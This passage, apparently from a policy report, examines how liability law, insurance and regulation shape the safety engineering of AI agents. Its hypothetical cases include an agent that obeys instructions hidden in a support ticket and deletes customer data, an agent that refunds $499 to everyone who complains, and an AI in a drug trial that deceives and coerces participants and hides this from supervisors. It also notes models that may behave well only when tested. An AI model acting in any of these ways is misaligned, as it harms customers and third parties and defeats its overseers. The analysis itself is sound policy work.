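| The full loss, every time | $1,800,000 | Yes |
| The full loss, half the time | $900,000 | Yes |
| The full loss, one time in five | $360,000 | No |
| Ten years' fees ($600,000), every time | $540,000 | Yes |
| One year's fees ($60,000), every time | $54,000 | No |

Even if every customer collected, the cap would have to be about $444,000, or 7.4 times annual fees, before the gate paid for itself. A customer that negotiates a higher cap protects itself but barely changes the vendor's calculation. The vendor would have no reason to build the gate for everyone until about 71% of customers had caps of ten times their annual fees.

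Customers could also pay for the gate directly. Shavell notes that if customers know a product's risks perfectly, they pay less for a risky product, so the seller has the right incentive even without liability. The gate would reduce each customer's uncompensated expected loss by about $1,750 a year and cost the vendor $400 per customer. An informed customer should be willing to pay $1,000 more for a product with the gate, less than 2% of the customer's annual fee.

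A false approval claim removes this incentive. Customers won't pay extra for a gate they think they already have, and a competitor that really built one will struggle to charge for it. This is a strong economic reason to act against false safety claims before anyone is hurt. But informed customers do little to protect people who never chose the agent, such as the tenant in the elevator example.

### Why the vendor may never pay

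The vendor's chance of paying for a loss can fall short of 22% because several things have to go right for the customer. Suppose 60% of customers that suffer a loss trace it to the agent, half of those make a claim, and 60% of the claims succeed. The vendor then pays for only 18% of losses and has no reason to build the gate.

A wiped database is hard to miss, but a customer is much less likely to notice that an agent changed the totals on 40 invoices or sent a file to the wrong supplier. Even a customer who notices may struggle to prove what happened. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, Li observes that agents leave a thin audit trail and do not always behave the same way twice.

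Legal costs also discourage claims. Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. A customer whose damages are capped at $60,000 may reasonably decide not to bring a claim. The cap therefore reduces the number of claims as well as their size.

One solution is higher damages. If injurers pay for only a fraction q of the harm they cause, damages of h/q for a harm of h restore the right incentive. If q is 18%, the vendor would owe about $11 million for each $2 million loss it is held liable for. Punitive damages sometimes have this effect, but courts award them for serious wrongdoing, not because a company was hard to catch.

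Some vendors will also be unable to pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a flaw in the agent gives an attacker a 0.5% chance each year of deleting all 1,000 customers' data, causing a $2 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million a year. But a vendor with $50 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so its own expected cost is $250,000 a year, even without a liability cap. It would reject a $1 million safeguard that prevented the whole loss.

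Safety regulation does not depend on the vendor's assets, which is an advantage for risks of this kind. But Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that regulation alone doesn't reduce risk by the right amount either, because regulators know too little. Lawmakers can also require companies to hold minimum assets, or hold another party liable if it has some control over the risk. For agents, that party would often be the model's developer.

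Penalties can be too small to make a vendor spend more on safety. SB 53 allows a penalty of at most $1 million for one violation. A 10% chance of paying that maximum costs a company $100,000 on average, a quarter of the price of the gate. When the penalty is for a false statement, a vendor can also avoid it by leaving out the claim instead of building the safety feature.

### Promising less

A vendor can escape future liability for a false claim by changing the words, whereas negligence and product liability depend mainly on how safe the agent is. The hypothetical vendor could spend $400,000 a year to make "cannot delete production data without human approval" true, or it could replace the sentence with "designed with human oversight in mind" at almost no cost. Tesla similarly changed its wording in California, dropping the name "Autopilot" from its marketing without changing its cars.

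The main cost of promising less is lost sales. If the vendor earns a profit of $40,000 a year on each customer, losing ten customers would cost as much as the gate. The vendor is better off keeping the approval promise and building the gate if more than 1% of its customers would leave without the promise. Deception law can therefore lead to better engineering when buyers care about a specific safeguard and ask about it, but it is more likely to produce vague marketing when they don't.

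Vendors can still sell AI agents without describing their safety features. More than half of the safety entries in the AI Agent Index were blank, and the products sold anyway. Many buyers probably don't notice a missing statement. In theory, silence should always lose a vendor sales, because buyers would assume that a vendor who said nothing about sandboxing had no sandbox. Every vendor with a decent one would then describe it, and only the worst would stay quiet.

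Still, a vaguer promise is better than a false one, because it doesn't discourage customers from restricting the agent's login.

Lawmakers can also require vendors to disclose safety information. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but it exempts most agent vendors. The EU's disclosure rule for product liability cases applies only after someone has been hurt. A rule better suited to agents would require every vendor to state whether its product enforces an approval step with a permission limit or only through the model's training. Complying would cost little because vendors already know the answer. A false answer would also be easy to challenge.

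Publishing reports of incidents could also help. A report from the Washington think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the US aviation reporting system. There is some evidence from medicine that public reports affect lawsuits. The Food and Drug Administration usually publishes reports of problems with medical devices, but from 1999 to 2019 it kept reports on 100 types of device in a separate system that it never disclosed. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that whether reports were public substantially affected the likelihood of litigation. A searchable record of agent failures could similarly raise the chance that a vendor has to pay.

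### Evidence from medical devices

The best evidence on how liability changes what companies build comes from medical devices. It suggests that liability can make products safer but can also do damage when it falls on the wrong company.

In the 1980s, large chemical companies such as DuPont sold polymers to makers of medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Patients sued DuPont instead, because it could afford to pay. Similar suits followed against suppliers of silicone for breast implants, and many suppliers stopped selling to implant makers.

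*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measured the effect using US medical device patents from 1985 to 1995. It compared patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other devices before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The decline was larger for US companies than for foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This makes it less likely that the decline came from patients losing interest in implants. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any gains from greater safety.

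In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making a medical implant. Implant patents recovered gradually four to five years later. DuPont's innovation in polymers had not suffered, because implants were only a small part of its market.

Like DuPont, a model developer supplies a general-purpose input to many industries, and injured people may sue it when a small vendor cannot pay. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers could withdraw for these reasons. But agents are an important business for model developers, so they are more likely to raise prices or restrict high-risk uses than to leave the market. A developer can also make an agent safer by training the model better, whereas a polymer supplier did not design the implants. A complete exemption for developers would therefore remove a useful incentive to improve safety, which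 the 1998 law did not do.

Galasso and Luo (2024) studied suits against medical device makers, following 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of suits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply for FDA approval of a new product of that type. The suits lasted about seven years on average. The slowdown did not spread to the company's other products or its patenting, and it ended soon after the litigation did.

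Devices introduced during or after litigation were also less likely to be linked to deaths and injuries, and companies filed more safety-related patents. This suggests that liability could improve agents too, but an agent vendor may release many versions in seven years, so a verdict could come long after the faulty version is gone. Injured patients can also sue in large numbers, while the typical agent customer has lost only money and has signed a contract with a liability cap and an arbitration clause. The effect will probably be weaker for office agents than for agents that can hurt people.

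The study also suggests that lawsuits can delay improvements. Lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation, because claimants may use the change as evidence that the old design was defective. For this reason, a vendor might put off adding an approval gate after a deletion, leaving its other customers at risk.

Galasso and Luo describe two older studies that found liability tended to encourage innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large US companies with higher spending on liability insurance in the 1980s also did more research relative to their size. This is only a correlation, and companies that develop many new products may need more insurance. Galasso and Luo's own 2017 study is stronger evidence. It found that when states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, medical device patenting fell significantly compared with other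 states, probably because doctors had less need for technology that prevents injuries. Businesses that deploy agents are in a similar position to doctors, since being liable for what their agents do gives them a reason to buy safer ones.

The evidence from data security, which is closer to agent safety, is less precise and less encouraging. Calo told Axios that negligence law has pushed companies towards stronger testing and controls in computer security and could do the same for AI. But companies pass much of their liability for breaches to insurers. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, summarised by CSIS, concluded that cyber insurers largely failed to improve their customers' security. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements, enforced them inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to finance more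 attacks.

### How insurance changes the incentive

Insurance can preserve the incentive to take care. In Shavell's model, an insurer that can observe a company's safeguards charges a premium of p(x)h, so the company's total cost is again x + p(x)h. If the hypothetical vendor had no liability cap and bought full cover at cost, its premium would be $2 million a year without the gate and $200,000 with it, so it would build the gate to save $1.8 million a year in premiums.

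An insurer that could not tell whether the gate existed would have to charge the same premium either way, so the vendor would save nothing on premiums by building it. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers usually respond by covering only part of the loss, so the policyholder still has some reason to be careful.

With the cap in place, the vendor's premium would be about $60,000, and even a perfectly informed insurer could discount it by only $54,000 for the gate. Liability insurance therefore cannot restore the incentive that the contract has removed. The customer's own insurer may have a better reason to insist on the gate, because it could have to cover the rest of the $2 million.

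### What insurers now exclude and cover

Many existing business policies may cover AI losses simply because they don't mention AI, but insurers are preparing to change that. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Insurers that file for exclusions won't necessarily use them. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it.

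The most widely available exclusions come from ISO, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage caused by a company's products or completed work. If the vendor in the elevator example had a general liability policy with the broadest exclusion, the policy might not pay for the tenant's broken leg. In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for agents.

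The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further. Its "absolute" exclusion, for policies that cover professional errors and company directors, applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. According to *The AI Coverage Gap*, a guide by the law firm Lathrop GPM, exclusions of this type can apply to allegedly inadequate AI controls and a company's statements about its AI's capabilities or risks. A vendor with such a policy might have to pay the full cost of a false safety claim itself. That gives a solvent vendor a stronger reason to be accurate, but makes a small one more likely to fail to pay its customers.

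Cyber insurers have been more accommodating, and most are clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Coverage is less certain for losses that involve no attacker and no unauthorised access. The malicious support ticket in the hypothetical case involves an attacker, but a policy written for hacking may not cover the loss when an agent deletes a database by mistake, using a login its owner gave it.

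A small market in dedicated AI policies is growing to fill the gaps.

| Insurer or seller | What the policy covers | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false outputs and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI agents, including ElevenLabs' voice agents | $50 million |
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs below an agreed level | Not given |
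| HSB | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a small business's use of AI | Partner insurers can approve up to $100,000 themselves |
| Cowbell | Agent liability for smaller companies | Not given |

HSB's policy, described in IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*, may not cover a purely financial loss. Cowbell launched its policy in November 2026 to cover situations that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

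All of these limits are small compared with the largest possible losses. If one attack deleted the data of all 1,000 customers, a $50 million policy would cover 2.5% of the $2 billion loss. Insurers especially worry about this kind of event because many businesses rely on the same few models and could all make claims at once. OpenAI reportedly had cover of only up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make liability insurance compulsory for AI companies, as it is for nuclear plants. That would help when a vendor is insolvent, but only if insurers were willing to sell enough cover.

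### Whether safer agents get cheaper insurance

Some insurers examine an agent before they cover it. ElevenLabs obtained its insurance through AIUC-1 certification, which puts an AI system through more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. BSI, a standards and auditing company, audits the governance, policies and operational controls of businesses that seek the certificate. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a company governs its AI. Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance.

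AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. This creates a conflict of interest, since a lenient test brings in more customers. But an insurance seller that shares in the losses also has a reason to test properly, unlike an auditor paid only a fee.

Most insurers cannot yet price safeguards accurately. CSIS explains that they often can't see which models a customer uses, what it uses them for, or whether its controls exist. They also have little idea what a typical loss costs. AI-related losses so far range from Air Canada's C$812 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In February 2026, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re said that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

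Insurers' experience with cyber insurance may not help them much with AI risk. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the claim, since her company aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk. But it is plausible, because a firewall does not stop an agent from misusing access that the customer gave it.

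Insurers may base their prices more on a product's design as they learn. The broker Lockton warned that agents making transactions on their own could lead to different underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). An insurer that took this view would give little credit for an approval prompt that employees click through in a second, and more for a login that doesn't let the agent delete anything.

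A policy like Munich Re's could also help buyers judge a rate claim. The insurer and its customer agree on a target error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse. To insure the hypothetical vendor's 99.9% figure, an insurer would have to study the vendor's tests and agree with the vendor on how to count harmful instructions in real use, which would be difficult. But a buyer could learn a lot from whether any insurer would cover the figure, and at what price.

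## Which alignment work liability would reward

Liability rewards a safeguard if a court can tell whether the vendor had it, or if the vendor must pay for failures regardless of its precautions. Liability therefore affects which alignment engineering gets done. Alignment engineering makes an agent pursue what its principals (the people it acts for) intend and stay within the authority they gave it. Some of this work is easy to verify, such as giving the agent a login that cannot delete data. Other work is harder to verify because it changes a trained model in ways that even its developer cannot fully explain.

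### What a court can check

| Measure | What a court can check | Likely reward under current US law |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Whether the agent's login allowed the action | Strong |
| Approval gates | Whether a person confirmed the action, and what the prompt told them | Strong |
| Emergency stops | Whether the vendor could suspend the agent, and how fast | Strong if the vendor hosts the agent |
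| Logs | Whether records exist and are complete | Mixed, because they may help the claimant |
| Adversarial testing | What the vendor tested and what it found | Mixed, for the same reason |
| Monitoring | Whether an alarm went off and who responded | Moderate |
| Training methods | Failure rates before and after, if anyone measured them | Weak |
| Interpretability (research into why a model behaves as it does) | Usually very little | Very weak |

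These rewards are relative, since a liability cap can make all of them small.

Several doctrines favour permission limits. A limit can make an architecture claim true, which protects the vendor from a deception charge. It usually passes the Hand formula because it costs little, and a claimant can point to it as a reasonable alternative design. Since the LabMD decision, the FTC has also had a reason to write such limits into its orders. The FTC's criticism of Nomad for lacking a kill switch shows that emergency stops benefit similarly. Courts would favour visible features even more if they treated safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, as Mukherjee and Chang propose.

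But a permission limit does not make an agent pursue what its principals intend. Suppose a shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to $500 and tells it to keep customers happy. The agent refunds $499 to everyone who complains, so 1,000 complaints cost the shop $499,000. Every refund was within the limit, and a lower limit would have blocked some refunds that customers deserved. Better training might have prevented this, but the shop would struggle to prove that a reasonable vendor would have trained the agent differently.

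A court could judge training by its results instead. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that courts in car cases look at fatality rates and the maker's release decisions. They don't need to open a model's "black box", just as they don't need neuroscience to judge a careless driver. This approach would suit agents if vendors reported comparable failure rates, but they mostly don't.

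Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, also proposes a malfunction rule for negligence cases. A claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if an AI system did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong for a person, or if it violated a clear safety expectation. Many states already have a similar rule in product liability. The rule would make a vendor's liability depend more on how its agent behaves, so training that prevented unauthorised deletions would reduce that liability even if no judge understood the training. The rule would reward interpretability work less, because a vendor that understands its model better but does not change it has not reduced any risk and may have found defects that a claimant can use.

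### The case for relying on liability

Developers and vendors know more about their systems than any regulator does. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil uses this to argue that if companies expect to pay for the harm they cause, they will look for the most cost-effective ways to prevent it, without an official having to decide how they should train a model.

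The duty of care also grows as methods improve. Hand expected tug owners to use radios once cheap ones were available. If one vendor shows that a new training method halves unauthorised actions at modest cost, a competitor that ignores it will have more difficulty defending its own training method. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could strengthen this effect by imposing extra damages on a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used.

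Weil thinks negligence law does not reward the most valuable alignment work, because it requires only well-established precautions and nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. Under strict liability, a company would also pay for failures that current methods cannot prevent, so it would have a reason to invent better methods.

Ramakrishnan replies that a company can be negligent simply for releasing a dangerous system. He cites Lance v. Wyeth (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers said they had taken reasonable precautions.

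This is a good answer for agents whose risks outweigh their benefits. But Weil has the better argument about research, because a reasonable vendor would sell a very useful agent despite a few failures that nobody can yet prevent, and negligence liability gives that vendor little reason to study those failures.

As Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024), companies would fund too little research even under strict liability, because others can use their discoveries without paying. Suppose a better training method costs $5 million to develop and would save each of 20 vendors $1 million in claims. It would save the industry $20 million, but no vendor would pay to develop it alone. Weil suggests prizes and other subsidies for such work.

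### How liability can misdirect safety work

Liability may also push companies towards safeguards that mainly look good in court. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect insurers to respond to greater liability by bringing in lawyers or requiring "symbolic safeguards". Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on how to make many AI systems safer, beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

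Liability may lead vendors to prioritise safety work that they can show a jury. A vendor with one small safety team may, for example, add an extra confirmation box before investigating why its agent obeys instructions hidden in emails. Three months of that investigation might prevent more harm but produce nothing a jury would recognise. The evidence for this concern comes mostly from cyber insurance, and nobody appears to have measured the effect for agents.

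Liability can also make agents too cautious, because a vendor pays for its agent's harmful actions but not for the useful actions it blocks. Suppose the hypothetical vendor required approval for all 200 actions its agent takes each day, instead of only for deletions. If each approval took ten seconds, a customer would spend 33 minutes a day on them, or about 139 hours over 250 working days. At $50 an hour, this would cost about $6,900 a year, while requiring approval for deletions avoids only $1,800 of expected loss per customer. Competition should limit the problem, since customers notice constant prompts immediately and can switch to another agent.

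Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability would discourage useful AI more broadly, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but collect only part of the benefit. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits directly than let developers impose risks on others.

The most serious weakness of liability is the judgment-proof problem. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table add the cost of each programme to the expected damage.

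| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected total for the developer under strict liability | Expected total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

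The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a developer that takes enough care escapes liability. His figures only partly support this. If courts required the advanced programme, the developer would adopt it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. But if they required the comprehensive programme, the developer would save money by staying with the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

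Liability could increase the danger after a first disaster. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may gamble on a risky new model that could earn enough to save the company.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model state bill on liability for catastrophes that frontier models cause, including those with at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill would apply only to frontier developers, not to start-ups or deployers. It would make compensation easier to win, but strict liability alone cannot make a bankrupt developer pay.

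### Testing creates evidence

A vendor that looks for failures through red-teaming also creates messages, test notes and reports that claimants can use against it. IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* warns that opposing lawyers may search these records for signs that the company knew of a flaw and did too little about it. Such evidence can support punitive damages as well as compensation.

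The hypothetical vendor's figures show how strong this disincentive can be. Suppose a test would reveal that the agent sometimes skips the approval step. Ignoring the cost of the test, the vendor has three choices:

| Choice | Expected yearly cost to the vendor |
|---|---|
| Does not test, and pays the capped amount for one deletion | $60,000 |
| Tests, finds the fault and builds the approval gate | $406,000 |
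| Tests, finds the fault and keeps selling without a fix or warning | Up to $2 million, if its knowledge lifts the cap |

Not testing costs a vendor the least as long as a court treats the vendor's ignorance as ordinary carelessness. But a vendor that advertises an approval step without checking that it works may be reckless, and recklessness can be enough to establish fraud.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues the opposite, that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. Both views can be right, because test records help a vendor that fixes the problems it finds and hurt one that doesn't. But a vendor has to decide whether to test before it knows how much the repairs will cost.

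Replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve this problem. Ramakrishnan notes that proof of what a company knew would still increase damages, and that proof of causation would become even more important. Suppose a vendor can either host its agent and log every action, or let customers run the agent themselves without logs. Under either rule, the vendor benefits if nobody can prove that its agent caused a loss, but under negligence a jury could hold the riskier choice of going without logs against it.

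### Safe harbours, privilege and protected reports

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) includes a narrow safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. Under the Act, a court cannot hold a company liable for a violation that the company discovers through testing, including adversarial testing.

The defence applies only to suits by the state's attorney general under that Act, which mainly bans AI built for harmful purposes, such as encouraging crime or self-harm. An agent that skips an approval step would rarely violate the Act. The defence does not keep test results out of a customer's negligence suit. The clause on testing doesn't require the company to fix what it finds, although a separate provision lets a company avoid a suit by correcting the violation within 60 days of a notice.

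Other proposals offer broader protection. California's SB 813 would have shielded companies from some liability if an independent organisation certified that they met a heightened standard of care, but it did not fully advance in 2025, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The RISE Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would give developers conditional immunity for some AI errors and sets out what their public documentation should contain.

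The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* would protect frontier developers that publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. This protection would not cover a company that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, as Tolomia reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026). Elena Gurevich, a lawyer quoted in PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, objected that liability would be "reduced to compliance rituals".

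The objection is strong when a company can earn protection from liability by publishing documents, which may reveal little about how its system behaves. Certification is better if the certifier tests the system. But a fixed checklist would keep the duty of care from becoming stricter, because a vendor that already met the checklist would gain no further protection by adopting a better method.

A company could also have its lawyers direct its testing. Attorney-client privilege may then keep its confidential communications with them out of court, though it does not protect the underlying facts. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, lawyers overseeing cybersecurity investigations sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, so insurers could not learn which ones worked. Privilege might lead vendors to test more while making it harder for others to learn from the results.

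Protected incident reports could partly avoid that drawback. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals report errors to specialist safety organisations and generally keeps those reports out of malpractice suits, though patients can still use their medical records. A similar law for agents could protect a vendor's report on a failure but leave the agent's logs available to the customer. The customer would lose some evidence of what the vendor knew, which could matter when only fraud or gross negligence lifts the liability cap. This still seems a better compromise than immunity, because the customer could sue and other vendors could learn from the failure.

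Ramakrishnan would instead penalise companies that don't look for problems. His proposals include extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harms or to hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for not hiring such evaluators. For the hypothetical vendor, testing and building the gate would become the cheapest choice if extra damages exceeded $346,000 per deletion. Ramakrishnan doubts that such measures could fully counteract the incentive not to look for problems.

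### Weil's proposal for near-misses

Weil wants courts to use small failures to charge companies for risks too large to insure. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total.

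Suppose the jury also finds that deploying this system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had money and a court could still make it pay.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one claimant's punitive damages:

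S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate. CP ÷ CT is the claimant's share of the harm that courts can compensate. EP measures how much the larger risk falls when the company takes precautions against this claimant's injury, and EA is the average for all such injuries. The participants in the drug trial suffered identical harm, so EP ÷ EA is 1 and each receives a hundredth of the $2 billion.

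This formula would reward safety work that ordinary damages do not. The earlier flaw could wipe out all 1,000 customers' data, with an expected loss of $10 million a year, but the vendor, with only $50 million in assets, had no reason to buy a $1 million safeguard against it. Suppose that the same flaw causes one smaller deletion a year, and that a court adds $10 million in punitive damages, which the contract's cap would not limit. If customers won only 18% of these cases, the vendor would still expect to pay $1.8 million a year. The safeguard would then be worth buying even if it did nothing to prevent the smaller deletions.

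Weil concedes that current law is a major obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and he knows of no precedent for basing them on a catastrophe that did not happen. The Constitution also limits them. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards well above a single-digit multiple of compensation are constitutional, and in the drug trial the multiple would be 200. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. Weil thinks legislation is more likely to succeed than asking judges to change the rules, but a statute could not remove the constitutional limits.

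The size of the risk is also very hard to estimate. If the chance of catastrophe in the drug trial were 0.02% instead of 0.2%, punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates and that a jury has the advantage of having seen the system fail. He suggests using model evaluations to estimate how likely each path to catastrophe is. His reply is only partly convincing, because a jury has to name a sum, while a regulator can require an obviously useful safeguard without settling on an exact probability.

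In the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil also acknowledged that companies might eliminate the small failures that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the underlying risk. For example, a developer could train a model not to deceive people in clinical trials while leaving it willing to deceive them elsewhere. The ratio EP ÷ EA is meant to address this by giving larger awards for injuries whose prevention would also reduce the underlying risk, but someone would have to measure the ratio.

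The proposal also depends on near-misses being fairly common. If the vendor's flaw caused a smaller deletion only once in 20 years, one award would have to cover 20 years of risk, or $200 million. This is four times the vendor's assets, so the threat would again be too weak.

Weil would therefore also require companies to carry liability insurance that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. A company could not deploy its model unless it bought a policy or showed that it had enough capital of its own. This would give insurers much of the power of a licensing agency.

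### Liability compared with licensing and outside testing

Regulators can require safety work before anyone is hurt, whether or not the company could pay for the damage. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate their risks and must give independent parties the power to check that they do.

Weil objects that agencies know less than developers and will therefore make some rules too strict and others too weak. He also thinks companies that expect to be liable would adopt the clearly worthwhile precautions anyway. The hypothetical vendor is a counterexample because it has no financial reason to build its approval gate. Weil is more persuasive on research, since a regulator can easily require a known safeguard but cannot order a company to discover a new one.

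Required outside testing depends less on regulators' own expertise. An Illinois law taking effect in January 2027 will make large frontier developers report major safety incidents and undergo regular independent audits, according to MeriTalk SLG. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would go further by requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. A government-licensed organisation would also assess whether the very largest developers' frameworks and safeguards are adequate. This assessment is more valuable than the compliance audit because a company can comply perfectly with a weak framework.

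A licensed organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. This would give it a strong reason to test thoroughly. Independence may be harder to achieve. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of frontier developers founded many of the leading testing organisations, that some may still hold shares in those developers, and that the organisations rely on the developers' voluntary cooperation for access.

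Outside testers could encourage alignment work that courts mostly cannot see. They can measure a model's behaviour before release and ask the developer to retrain it. With access to the model's internals, they could also use interpretability to investigate whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test. Such testing would give developers a practical reason to make their models easier to interpret.

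However, rules can quickly become outdated. An article in Lawfare gives the example of a rule that requires audits only above a fixed model size, which would miss smaller models that later became dangerous. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers of the largest models, so it would not apply to the hypothetical vendor. Liability covers every vendor and doesn't require a new law.

An insurance requirement could combine some advantages of both approaches. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes requiring major frontier developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together. Because members would share the cost of one another's disasters, they would have reasons to inspect one another and fund research that none would pay for alone. Trout works for the insurance seller AIUC, though the company did not fund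 the research. Trout does not expect such an insurer to emerge by default, so the plan would still need a law.

Mandatory reporting could also make liability reward better alignment work. Schwarcz and Wolff favour reporting rules because the reports would show which safeguards companies use and how well those safeguards prevent incidents. If the reports showed that a training method had halved unauthorised actions at several vendors, a claimant could argue that a reasonable vendor would have adopted it. Courts could then recognise good training without understanding how it works.
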